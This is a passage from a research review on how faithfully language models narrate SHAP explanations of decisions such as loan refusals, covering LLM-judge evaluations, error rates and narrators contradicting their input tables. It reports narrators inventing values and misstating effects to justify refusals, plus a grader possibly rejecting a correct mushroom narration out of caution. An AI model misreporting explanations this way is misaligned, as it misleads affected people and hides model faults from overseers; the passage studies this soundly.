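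However, this method barely detects the errors that matter most. When the researchers reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign in the narrator's table, rank accuracy fell to nearly zero, but the average similarity to the human texts, normally about 0.92 or 0.93, fell by at most 0.011. Two letters about the same loan share most of their words even if one gets every direction wrong, so similarity can help match a text to its applicant but can't show that the text is right.

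### Asking a language model for a grade

An LLM judge reads the whole narration, so it could in principle catch errors that nobody listed in advance. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a Narrator and a Grader, both using GPT-4o. The Grader scores each narration on four measures.

| Measure | Scale | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | 4 | every stated value, contribution and direction is correct |
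| Completeness | 0 to 2 | 2 | every feature appears with its value and direction |
| Fluency | 0 to 4 | 1 | the style matches a few sample narrations |
| Conciseness | 0 to 4 | 1 | the text stays within a set number of words per feature |

A program calculates conciseness from the word count. For the other three measures, GPT-4o grades each narration five times and the system averages the results. With $A$, $C$, $F$ and $S$ for the four measures in the table's order, the total is

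$$G = 4A + 2C + F + S$$

which has a maximum of 16. The first faulty narration of the loan applicant would get 0 for accuracy and 2 weighted points for completeness, because it mentions every feature but leaves out one value. If its style and length were ideal, its total would be 10. A completely accurate and complete narration that was far too long and in the wrong style would get 8. The total can therefore rank a false narration above a true one, so anyone using it as a safeguard should also set a separate minimum for accuracy. The accuracy rubric doesn't mention the order of importance either, so swapping the top two features might cost nothing.

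To tune the Grader, Zytek and colleagues put together 50 explanation-narration pairs and graded them by hand. Of the narrations, 34 were accurate and 16 had a wrong value or direction. An early version of the Grader regularly missed wrong directions when the values were right, and marked accurate narrations as wrong when they left out some values. The researchers added an instruction for each problem and asked GPT-4o to reason in steps before grading. The final version agreed with them on 48 of the 50 pairs, passing one faulty narration and rejecting one accurate one. The Grader also ended up agreeing with them on 48 of a second set of 50 pairs, which were graded for completeness.

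That 96% agreement is probably too optimistic for new narrations, because the researchers kept adjusting the prompt on those same pairs until agreement reached at least 95%. They had also planned a middle grade for narrations that are accurate but misleading, but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. As a result, a narration that gets every number right but gives the wrong overall impression counts as accurate.

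### Trouble with mushrooms and large files

Zytek and colleagues then used the Grader on 2,197 narrations of SHAP explanations for house prices, student results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. They made nine small collections from these subjects, and each collection had hand-written sample narrations in its own style. Generating and grading all the narrations cost about $8.44, or less than half a cent each.

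With no samples in its prompt, the Narrator got the full 4 points for both accuracy and completeness but only 2.47 for fluency. Adding one hand-written sample raised fluency to 3.62 but lowered accuracy to 3.29. The best total, 15.03, came from one hand-written sample and three generated by a program, with accuracy at 3.80. But the program kept only samples that the Grader had scored as perfectly accurate, and the same Grader scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from imitating texts that this particular Grader scores highly.

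The averages hide large differences in accuracy. In the two best set-ups, seven of the nine collections scored above 3.5 for accuracy, but one mushroom collection scored 1.76 and one PDF collection scored 0. Good style and length still brought the PDF collection's total to 10.83, close to the 11.32 that the Narrator averaged without samples, when its accuracy was perfect.

Zytek and colleagues suspect that comparative words caused the zero. The sample narrations for that collection use phrases like "the large metadata size", and the Grader had no information about how large such files usually are, so it may have marked the phrases as errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sample printed for the other PDF collection also calls the file's size "larger", and that collection got a perfect accuracy score.

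Neither type of check can verify comparative words. For "a long loan", an extraction model returns a blank, which the program ignores, while the Grader may reject the phrase even if it's true. Verifying it would require the feature's average or distribution, which Zytek and colleagues propose supplying in future versions.

In one mushroom explanation, both the lack of odour and the broad gills raised the predicted chance that the mushroom was poisonous. The narration reported exactly that, but the Grader wrongly gave it 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o's safety training makes it cautious about poisonous mushrooms. The statement may instead have conflicted with what GPT-4o had learned about mushrooms, since the absence of odour lowers the risk in the sample narration for this collection. In either case, a program comparing extracted signs with the table would have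 passed the sentence, because it doesn't use any knowledge of mushrooms.

### A high grade with nothing to narrate

If a judge's score measures how well a text conveys an explanation, a text written without that explanation should score low. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Four forecasting models predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and three language models explained the forecasts using eight kinds of prompt. For three of the forecasting models, the language model received a SHAP table, a LIME table or no attributions. Without attributions, it still had the forecast, the input values and figures on the forecasting model's past performance.

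Two judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the resulting 660 texts from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They used a method called G-Eval, which weights each possible score by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i)$$

If a judge assigns 70% probability to a score of 4 and 30% to a score of 5, the text's score is 4.3. The table shows the averages for the three forecasting models with results in all three conditions.

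| Narrator received | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME values | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| no attributions | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Adding SHAP or LIME raised the average score by 0.04 points. The only statistically significant difference was in relevance to experts, where whether the model received SHAP, LIME or neither accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. With attributions, GPT-4o gained 0.3 points on that criterion and DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.2, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B did not improve.

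Of these scores, accuracy is the most troubling for anyone who wants to use them to check narrations. Lukassen and colleagues define it as faithfulness to the attribution values, with correct signs and approximate magnitudes, yet narrators that were given no attributions still averaged 4.49. The researchers interpret this to mean that language models accurately report whatever information they get. That is plausible, but it also means that a high accuracy score doesn't show that a text conveys an explanation, or even that its narrator was given one.

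Electricity use is easy to guess about because it is common knowledge that households use more power in winter. A language model can use that knowledge to write a sensible account of almost any forecast. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narrator's ability matters more for quality than the explanation method does. This is a fair summary of the scores, but it doesn't show that SHAP can be left out, because nobody tested whether the accounts written without attributions correctly identified what the forecasting models had used.

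The choice of narrator had a much larger effect than the attributions, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation, depending on the criterion. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3-8B 3.90. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, and the other judge, GPT-4, comes from the same family as GPT-4o. LLM judges tend to favour text from their own family, and averaging two judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Neither judge was from Llama's family, but Llama was also by far the smallest of the three narrators and may simply have written worse texts.

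Texts about forecasts from SARIMAX, a classical model whose coefficients a statistician can read directly, got the lowest scores. Without attributions, they averaged 4.10, against 4.39 for XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models may have been trained on more writing about feature importance than about coefficients, but they didn't test this. They also didn't ask people to rate the texts, which makes the result hard to interpret, because G-Eval scores correlated only moderately with human judgements in earlier work (0.514).

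### Grading the explanation method itself

A developer might also hope to use a judge on the first layer of faithfulness, which is whether the SHAP table describes the prediction model at all. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the direct outputs of SHAP, LIME and three other explanation methods, without narration. It rated eight qualities from 1 to 7, in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. For faithfulness, the prompt asked how closely the explanation reflected the prediction model's real reasoning. GPT-5.4 could not run the prediction model. It received the explanation, the name of the explanation method, and a description of the task, data and type of model. For explanations of single predictions, it also received the prediction and some input values.

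The researchers compared these ratings with a perturbation test, which does run the model. Much like Chen and colleagues' test on LendingClub loans, it removes features in rank order and measures how much the output changes. A better explanation should produce a larger change. For SHAP and LIME, the correlation between this measure and judged faithfulness was −0.127 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the relationship was weak and in the wrong direction. For classification models alone, the correlation was −0.004.

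Judged faithfulness correlated with stability, which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The correlation was 0.749 for the stability of the feature ranking. But a method that returned the same wrong table for every applicant would be perfectly stable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also warn that the correlation may partly arise because SHAP scored higher than LIME on both measures. Across all five methods, the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in judged faithfulness. Since the prompt named the method, GPT-5.4 may have rated the method's reputation more than the particular output, and the study doesn't separate these two possibilities.

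The perturbation test isn't a perfect standard either. Like interventional SHAP, it can run the model on combinations of features that never occur, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues argue that each technical test captures only one aspect of faithfulness. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the judge's ratings are wrong. But unless they match some other test, there is little reason to trust them as a measure of faithfulness to the model.

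Agreement between human and model ratings can't establish that a narration is faithful. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 participants to rate explanations from a customer-churn dataset, and the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a correlation of 0.693. That figure combines eight qualities for four text explanations, so it could largely reflect agreement about which qualities generally score well. The correlation was −0.894 for actionability, meaning how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step, and 0.8 for faithfulness, but each of these figures rests on only four explanations. Neither the participants nor GPT-5.4 could run the prediction model, so their agreement on faithfulness can only show a shared impression. A lender checking whether a model relied on the length of a loan has to change the length, run the model again and look at the new score.

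## What mistakes do narrators make, and how often?

Narrators usually copy values correctly. They make more mistakes in the order of features, and weaker models often reverse the direction of an effect. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable decisions to the people affected. The best narrator reported the direction of effects correctly 98.6% of the time, and the worst 71.2%.

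The model predicted a 70% risk of default for the invented loan applicant. Loan duration (+0.20), checking balance (+0.12) and savings (+0.08) raised the risk, and credit history (−0.05) lowered it. A narrator could make at least seven kinds of error about this table, including getting the direction of a feature's effect wrong.

| Error | Example | Correct information |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "The 24-month length of your loan raised your risk most." | The loan runs for 48 months. |
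| Reversed direction | "Your 'critical' credit history raised your risk." | It lowered the risk. |
| Wrong order | "Your savings mattered more than your checking balance." | The balance mattered more. |
| Omitted feature | "Two things raised your risk: the loan's length and your checking balance." | Low savings raised it too. |
| Minor feature promoted | "Your credit history had the largest effect." | It had the smallest effect. |
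| Wrong probability | "The model estimates your risk of default at 35%." | 35% is the average, and this applicant's risk is 70%. |
| Wording too vague to check | "Your savings also played a role." | The text gives no direction or rank. |

The standard accuracy scores don't separate all of these mistakes. A wrong order and a promoted feature both lower rank accuracy, though the second can mislead an applicant much more. Omissions don't lower sign or value accuracy, so Van den Bulck and colleagues separately report completeness, the share of the top three features that the text mentions. A promoted feature can also hide a reversed direction, because the researchers score directions only for the three features that the narration presents as most important. A feature displaced by a minor one therefore drops out of the sign score.

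Vague or contradictory wording is harder to classify. He and Martens describe a narration that covers a student's four main features in the right order but contradicts itself by introducing the last and least important one with "most critically". The extraction model ranked that feature second. In a football narration, possession "slightly" improved a team's chances and its shots gave a "minor" boost. This is arguably correct but too vague to show which mattered more.

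One narration can also contain several errors. In another student example from He and Martens, the narration gives the wrong figure for how often the student goes out, reverses the effect of weekend drinking and swaps two features in the ranking.

### Five narrators and 2,000 letters

Van den Bulck and colleagues took 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets and attached a hypothetical decision to each one. Depending on the dataset, a German loan applicant is refused credit, a Saudi employee is denied promotion, a Portuguese student must take remedial classes, or a US law school rejects an applicant. The predictions came from random forests trained on public data. Each narrator wrote one letter per person about the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent.

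| Narrator | Values | Directions | Order | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.9 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 99.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 97.0 |

The narrators differ most in how often they get directions wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one direction in 70 wrong, while GPT-4o mini got more than one in four wrong, mostly by presenting something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. The two most expensive models were also the most faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 25 times as much as GPT-4o mini per word of output.

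Narrators made fewer mistakes with values, and each scored at least 90% on every dataset, even though a stated value had to match the person's record exactly. Every narrator always stated the predicted probability correctly except Ministral, which got it right in only 90.5% of its letters to Saudi employees.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best narrator, was weakest at ordering features by importance. Across all five models, 82% of rank errors were reorderings of the correct top three features. Promoting a feature from outside the top three was rarer, and the two small models made 91% of these errors. A reordering misplaces two or three features, so if all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rank errors were reorderings, the 7.6% of positions it got wrong would mean that roughly 8% to 11% of its letters had the wrong order.

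How much a ranking error matters depends on the SHAP values, which rank accuracy ignores. Swapping two features with values of +0.121 and +0.120 hardly changes the explanation, but swapping loan duration (+0.20) with savings (+0.08) could lead the applicant to spend months saving when the length of the loan counted far more.

Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. GPT-4o mini got 89.2% of directions right for law school applicants, whose records have few features, but only 60.5% for German Credit, where random guessing would get 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had its worst result for order on German Credit, at 84.0%, although GPT-4.1 scored 93.0%. A bank therefore can't assume that a narrator's average accuracy applies to its own loan data.

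All these figures depend on an extraction model, Grok 4.20, whose maker produced none of the narrators. The researchers checked its readings of 100 letters by hand and found 94 completely correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of top features and one missed probability. One wrong direction among roughly 300 is an error rate of about 0.3%, which makes no practical difference to GPT-4o mini's result but is a noticeable fraction of the 1.4% of directions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently got wrong.

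### From features to whole letters

One reversed direction is enough to mislead an applicant, so the share of letters with every direction right matters more than accuracy per feature. If a narrator gets each direction right with probability $a$, a letter covers $n$ features, and errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all directions right}) = a^n$$

At 98.6% accuracy per feature, a letter with three features has a $0.986^3 \approx 0.96$ chance of getting every direction right, so about 4% of letters would contain at least one wrong direction. At GPT-4o mini's 71.2%, the chance is $0.712^3 \approx 0.36$, so nearly two-thirds of its letters would contain an error.

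Van den Bulck and colleagues found that errors cluster on particular feature values, so they aren't independent. The accuracy per feature, $a$, still limits the share of correct letters. That share is highest, at $a$, if each faulty letter has all of its directions wrong. It is lowest, at $1 - n(1-a)$, if each faulty letter has only one wrong direction, as long as that value isn't negative. The table applies these limits to letters that cover all three features.

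| Narrator | Directions right | Letters with all three right, if errors are independent | Lowest and highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 96% | 96–99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 84% | 83–94% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 72% | 69–90% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 44% | 29–76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 36% | 14–71% |

Assuming that errors are independent hardly matters for the best narrator, but it matters a lot for the small models, where clustering can make the result better or worse. If a narrator reverses one of the three features for every applicant and gets the other two right, its accuracy is 67%. About 30% of its letters would be correct if errors were independent, but none are. If it instead gets all three features wrong for one applicant in three and makes no errors for the others, its accuracy is still 67%, and so is the share of correct letters.

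He and Martens counted the narrations that contained errors. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025, explained 100 predictions about students, football matches, loans, diabetes and strokes, with four features in each text. Of the 100 narrations, 31 contained at least one error, or 30 when the researchers repeated the extraction, although the model's average scores were high, at 0.990 for values, 0.958 for directions and 0.900 for order.

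The averages imply 4 wrong values, 17 wrong directions and 40 wrong positions among the 400 features. If these errors were independent, about 47 narrations would contain at least one. The actual number is lower partly because swapping two features' positions counts as two errors, so the 40 wrong positions probably come from at most 20 narrations. Errors also occurred together, with eight in the German Credit set falling in only 3 of the 20 narrations.

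The rate of about 30% is probably too high for this narrator in general. He and Martens ran the narrator four times and deliberately kept the worst set of narratives, to leave more room for later improvement. Some of the flags were false alarms. But even if only half of the 31 flagged narratives were wrong, a lender using this narrator would send a faulty letter to about one applicant in seven.

Longer explanations are more likely to contain a mistake. When the same narrator described eight features instead of four, its accuracy for directions stayed at about 0.94 to 0.96, depending on the extraction model. But if each direction has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, 19% of four-feature texts and 34% of eight-feature texts would contain at least one reversal. Accuracy for order fell from about 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.78, perhaps because ranking eight features in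 words is harder than ranking four, for both the narrator and the extraction model.

### Some of the errors belong to the reader

He and Martens also had five other models write first drafts about the same predictions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 98.0% and 98.3% of directions right, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 96.8%, Mistral Medium 3.1 at 92.8% and Llama 3.3 70B at 92.0%. Accuracy on order varied much more, from 98.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 69.3% for Llama.

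However, each model extracted the claims from its own drafts, so a low score could mean poor writing or poor extraction. To help separate the two, the researchers later had all five models extract claims from the best and worst sets of drafts. Llama's drafts scored 69.3% for order with Llama as the extractor and 81.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek's drafts scored 98.0% with DeepSeek as the extractor and 91.5% with Llama. DeepSeek's drafts scored higher than Llama's with every extractor, so Llama was the weaker narrator, but changing the extractor could move a score by more than ten points.

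This makes small differences in rank accuracy between narrators hard to trust. If two language models disagree about which factor a letter presents as more important, two applicants might disagree as well. Some rank errors may therefore be real defects in the prose, even when the narrator never stated a false order.

### Earlier models and human writers

Burton and colleagues described the texts from their fine-tuned T5 and BART models as "fluent and largely accurate" and found that training on an expanded dataset reduced errors. T5 also answered questions about the numerical explanations with 91% accuracy, but that is a different task from writing a complete narration.

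In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four language models on 60 predictions about football matches, students and loans. The researchers also narrated the same predictions themselves, following the prompt they gave the models. The table shows the lowest and highest averages from four runs, in per cent.

| Writer | Values | Directions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.2–98.7 | 98.3–98.7 | 90.4–97.5 |
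| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.2–98.4 | 98.3–98.8 | 87.9–90.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 98.1–98.9 | 98.3–99.6 | 83.8–86.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.4–100 | 96.2 | 82.0–82.9 |
| The researchers | 93.3–95.4 | 97.1–97.5 | 93.6–96.6 |

People also made mistakes. Three of the four models did better than the researchers on directions, and all four did better on values, though the researchers generally did better on order. The extraction check turned up seven faulty or ambiguous texts among the 60 written by people, or about 12%. A bank that replaced its language model with human writers would still need to check their letters.

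The low human score for values may partly reflect rounding. The researchers had told the writers to avoid overly exact figures, such as a probability to three decimals, so the writers may also have rounded feature values, which the comparison could count as mistakes. The human texts were the same in all four runs, so the three-point range in their score for order came entirely from the extraction model.

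These writers were researchers who knew what SHAP values were and had time to write carefully. The result is weak evidence about loan officers who write dozens of letters a day. The officers may do worse, but they may also know the customer or the lending rules well enough to notice an odd explanation, which this comparison doesn't measure.

The models' scores also depended on detailed instructions. With a short prompt that had the same data but gave less guidance on what to emphasize, accuracy for directions fell to between 77% and 92%, depending on the model.

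### Why the newer rates can look worse

On German Credit, Mistral Large 2 got 98.8% of feature directions right in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' 2024 study, while a newer Mistral Large got only 81.0% in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study. The studies used different samples, so the gap doesn't show that the models became worse at narration. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues chose equal numbers of good and bad credit risks, while Van den Bulck and colleagues used only applicants the prediction model had rejected. The letters in the latter study had to explain a refusal even when some of the main features favoured the applicant, and many of the direction errors involved those features. The studies also differed in the number of features and the wording of the prompts.

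The rates for refused applicants matter more to a lender, because they are the people most likely to ask for an explanation and act on it. A test on a balanced sample could make a narrator look safe by missing most of the errors that would appear in rejection letters.

The models' ages also limit what these rates can show. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested models from GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but used a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their grammar and code. They expect faithfulness to keep improving as models do. That seems likely for the most capable models, since the best one tested already gets nearly every direction right. But some institutions may prefer small models they can run on their own computers, to keep applicants' data in-house. Ministral 14B, one such model released in December 2025, still got almost a quarter of the directions wrong.

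## Why do narrators contradict explanations that sound wrong?

Many wrong directions aren't random slips. Narrators tend to replace an effect that sounds wrong with one that sounds right. Early evidence for this came from an experiment in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave narrators SHAP tables that they had deliberately turned into nonsense. They took the four most important features for each of 60 predictions, reversed their order and flipped every sign. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The invented loan applicant's table would have changed like this:

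| Position | Original table | Inverted table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan duration (48 months), +0.20 | Credit history ("critical"), +0.20 |
| 2 | Checking balance (low), +0.12 | Savings (low), −0.12 |
| 3 | Savings (low), +0.08 | Checking balance (low), −0.08 |
| 4 | Credit history ("critical"), −0.05 | Loan duration (48 months), −0.05 |

A narrator that followed the inverted table would write that low savings and a long loan had lowered the applicant's risk. The researchers compared the narrations with the original tables, so a narrator that followed its prompt perfectly would score 0% for directions. With ordinary tables, the four narrators got at most about 4% of directions wrong, so the researchers expected a score of around 4%, but the actual scores were much higher. The table gives the lowest and highest averages from four runs, in per cent.

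| Narrator | Original directions restored | Original positions restored | Feature values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8–31.2 | 1.2–3.7 | 97.8–99.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.8–31.2 | 5.4–6.2 | 97.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.7–26.7 | 0.8–2.5 | 97.6–98.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 15.0–17.5 | 1.7–3.7 | 98.0–99.4 |

The narrators copied the values correctly and kept the inverted order, so they were clearly using the table. They contradicted it mainly on direction, probably because common sense is clear about whether scoring five goals helps a football team, but not about whether goals matter more than fouls.

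GPT-4o extracted the claims from every narration, and some signs may appear restored only because it misread odd sentences. Such errors can't easily explain why Mistral Large 2 restored only half as many signs as GPT-4o, since the extraction model was the same for both. No people narrated the inverted tables, so the experiment doesn't show whether human writers would make the same corrections.

### Past class failures

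Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pooled 320 narrations about students, from four narrators and four runs, to see which effects the narrators had changed. The error rate was highest for the number of classes a student had failed. This fits the idea that narrators correct unreasonable claims, because it is hard to see why failing more classes would help someone pass. The corrections also went in the intuitive direction, such as changing frequent nights out from an advantage back to a disadvantage.

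The researchers warn against reading much into the direction of the corrections. The sign of a SHAP value correlates strongly with whether the feature is above or below its average. For example, a student with more failures than average usually has a SHAP value that points towards failing. The inversion makes it point towards passing, so any mistake a narrator makes about the sign points it back towards failing. Even a narrator that flipped signs at random would therefore seem to be correcting them towards common sense.

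The caveat doesn't affect the total number of corrections, which was far above the ordinary error rate, or the concentration of errors on past failures. But that concentration comes from a single dataset of 20 students.

### Stored knowledge against the prompt

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that this is an example of a known problem, where a language model relies on what it learned in training even when a text in its prompt contradicts it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, for this problem. They first looked for facts on which a model gave the same answer however they phrased the question. They then gave the model a passage that supported or contradicted its answer, and told it to answer from the passage alone.

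Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its stored knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points from passages that agreed with its knowledge to implausible ones that contradicted it. But the contradiction made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. The inverted tables show a similar split between copying and interpreting. A narrator can copy "48 months" from its prompt, but it has to interpret a minus sign to say how the loan's length affected the prediction.

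*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), by an independent researcher, suggests that recent models are less likely to contradict the text they are given. The study put one false sentence, such as a wrong director for a film, in front of a question about the same fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question from memory, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second test, all five models also kept their answers more often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick dropped its answer 84.6% of the time for obscure facts but only 53.8% for famous ones.

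By this account, a model's behaviour depends on what the task asks it to use. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in only 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Many narration prompts ask for both the effects in the table and reasons that it doesn't contain, and asking for reasons may lead the model to use stored knowledge that contradicts the table. These experiments support the explanation but don't establish it, because none of them used SHAP tables and a film's director is a simpler fact than the direction of an effect.

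### Plausible falsehoods

Inverted tables are an extreme test, since few real explanations claim that low savings, a low balance and a long loan all reduce risk. Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same kind of error with unaltered tables and call it a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP table. In their letters about unfavourable decisions, the error was usually to present a feature in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. This accounted for 86% of all wrong directions.

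The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, misdescribed 51% to 59% of favourable features in this way, about as many as random guessing would, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3%. The small models were much better at describing features that counted against the person. GPT-4o mini got 28.8% of all directions wrong, and if 86% of those errors were on favourable features, it misdescribed only about 7% or 8% of unfavourable ones.

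In the German Credit data, three values sound bad but count in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. These accounted for 43% of the cases in that dataset where narrators got the direction of an effect wrong. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so only 80% to 94% of the time. The prompt also included how common each value was among accepted applicants, which should have made the table easier to believe.

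### Expectation or justification

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty letters and identified two mechanisms. In one, the narrator follows an expectation about a feature instead of the table. In the other, it misstates the facts to justify the decision.

The main example of the first mechanism comes from the Saudi employees. Having one to five years of work experience always lowered the prediction model's estimate of how likely a person was to leave. GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That may be a sensible belief about employees in general, but it doesn't match the pattern the prediction model had learned.

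Language models may form such expectations from little more than a feature's name. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) studied language models as classifiers of financial records, not as narrators. The models sometimes reported that a feature had a positive effect when SHAP values for their own classifications showed a strongly negative one. The paper attributes this to associations with the words in feature names. A label like "critical" could easily have the same effect on a narrator.

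The best example of the second mechanism is the students assigned to remedial classes. For a third of them, all three top features pointed towards passing, so the narrator had to explain the decision without an obvious reason for it. In these cases, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented strengths as risks, writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

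GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's real feature value with the most common one among accepted employees and adapted the explanation to match. For employees who had job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers", which supposedly suggested a lack of confidence in their current role.

The two mechanisms are hard to separate in the work-experience case. The letters all explained a refused promotion, so presenting short experience as a weakness both matched a common belief and helped justify the decision. The student case is clearer. Most people would expect never having failed a class to be good, and that expectation would have led the narrator to the correct direction, so it can't explain the error. In the German Credit letters, by contrast, GPT-4o mini ranked the checking account first regardless of its place in the table. The need to justify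 a refusal doesn't explain that, since any other unfavourable feature would have served as well.

The inverted tables may have triggered both mechanisms. The loan applicant's inverted contributions add up to −0.05, which would lower the risk from the average of 0.35 to 0.30, but the prompt would still give the prediction as 0.70. A narrator could restore the signs because low savings "should" raise the risk, or because the table no longer supports the prediction. To tell the two apart, researchers could have narrators describe the same odd feature for people who got a favourable decision. Errors due to justification should mostly disappear, while those due to expectation remain. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied only unfavourable decisions.

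### Blind errors with unequal effects

GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of short work experience for both men and women. But 53% of the 53 women in the Saudi sample had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the 47 men. As a result, it got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of the women but 70% of the men. The gap between age groups was just as wide, at 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones.

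To test whether the narrator was reacting to age itself, the researchers relabelled the young employees as older and changed nothing else in their records. Accuracy for the top feature barely moved, from 34% to 32%. The narrator also did much worse on these records than on those of employees who really were older. The difference therefore came from the rest of the record, mostly from work experience.

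Hiding sex or age therefore doesn't fix the problem. The prediction model never used either attribute, and the narrator can make the error without being given them. The number of years worked triggers the error, and a developer can't hide that without removing the explanation, because it was often the main factor in the prediction and the letter has to discuss it.

Similar gaps appeared elsewhere. Students in poorer health were more likely than those in good health to have three top features that all pointed towards passing (44% against 25%), so narrators more often invented risks for them. With health hidden from the narrator, Ministral 14B got 56% of directions right for these students and 75% for the others. Perhaps unexpectedly, older loan applicants were also at a disadvantage. When age was hidden, GPT-4o mini put features in the right order 64% of the time for applicants aged 30 or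 over, against 86% for younger ones.

Hiding the protected attributes sometimes made the letters less accurate. GPT-4o mini replaced employees' real answers about outside job offers in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the attributes and in 20 of 38 when it didn't. The share of correct values in women's letters fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. Ministral 14B showed the opposite pattern for young employees, getting directions right 80.7% of the time with the attributes hidden and 69.3% with them disclosed. Van den Bulck and colleagues don't explain why hiding the attributes would make a narrator invent more values. Hiding them does reduce differences in tone, which have another cause.

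Using a more faithful narrator removes these gaps. The study found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or between versions of the prompt, and none involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. With only 100 people per dataset, though, the study could have missed smaller differences. The two mechanisms don't explain all 19 differences, since the researchers list the cause of 6 as unclear.

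### What gets lost when odd attributions disappear

An odd SHAP value can be the first sign that a prediction model is faulty. Suppose a credit model has learned from errors in its training data that missed payments lower an applicant's risk. The SHAP tables would show this, and a faithful letter would list an applicant's missed payments as counting in their favour. The applicant or a loan officer might then ask what was wrong with the model. If the narrator instead wrote that the missed payments raised the risk, as missed payments usually do, nobody would have a reason to investigate, and the model would go on approving the wrong people.

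How well this hides the fault depends on how often the narrator corrects the odd effect. At the 15% to 31% rate seen with the inverted tables, most letters would still show the problem. At the rate at which GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of short work experience, an auditor who read 39 letters would find the odd effect in only two. Auditors could and should read the SHAP tables instead, but the people who receive the letters usually can't.

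The reasons narrators add don't reveal the error either. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues expected the reasons for inverted effects to sound strange, and therefore to have higher perplexity than usual. For Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large 2, perplexity fell instead. The researchers think the narrators were making the text as plausible as possible, whatever the table contained.

A language model used to check a narration may share the narrator's expectations and miss the error. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference, and compared its verdicts with those of people on 50 examples. It agreed with them less than they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, against 0.90). In one case, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o rejected an answer that repeated this advice, though its task was only to compare the answer with the reference.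 A judge like this could reject a faithful narration of an odd table, as may have happened with Explingo's mushrooms, and accept a plausible but false one. An extraction model may have the same expectations and misread an odd sentence.

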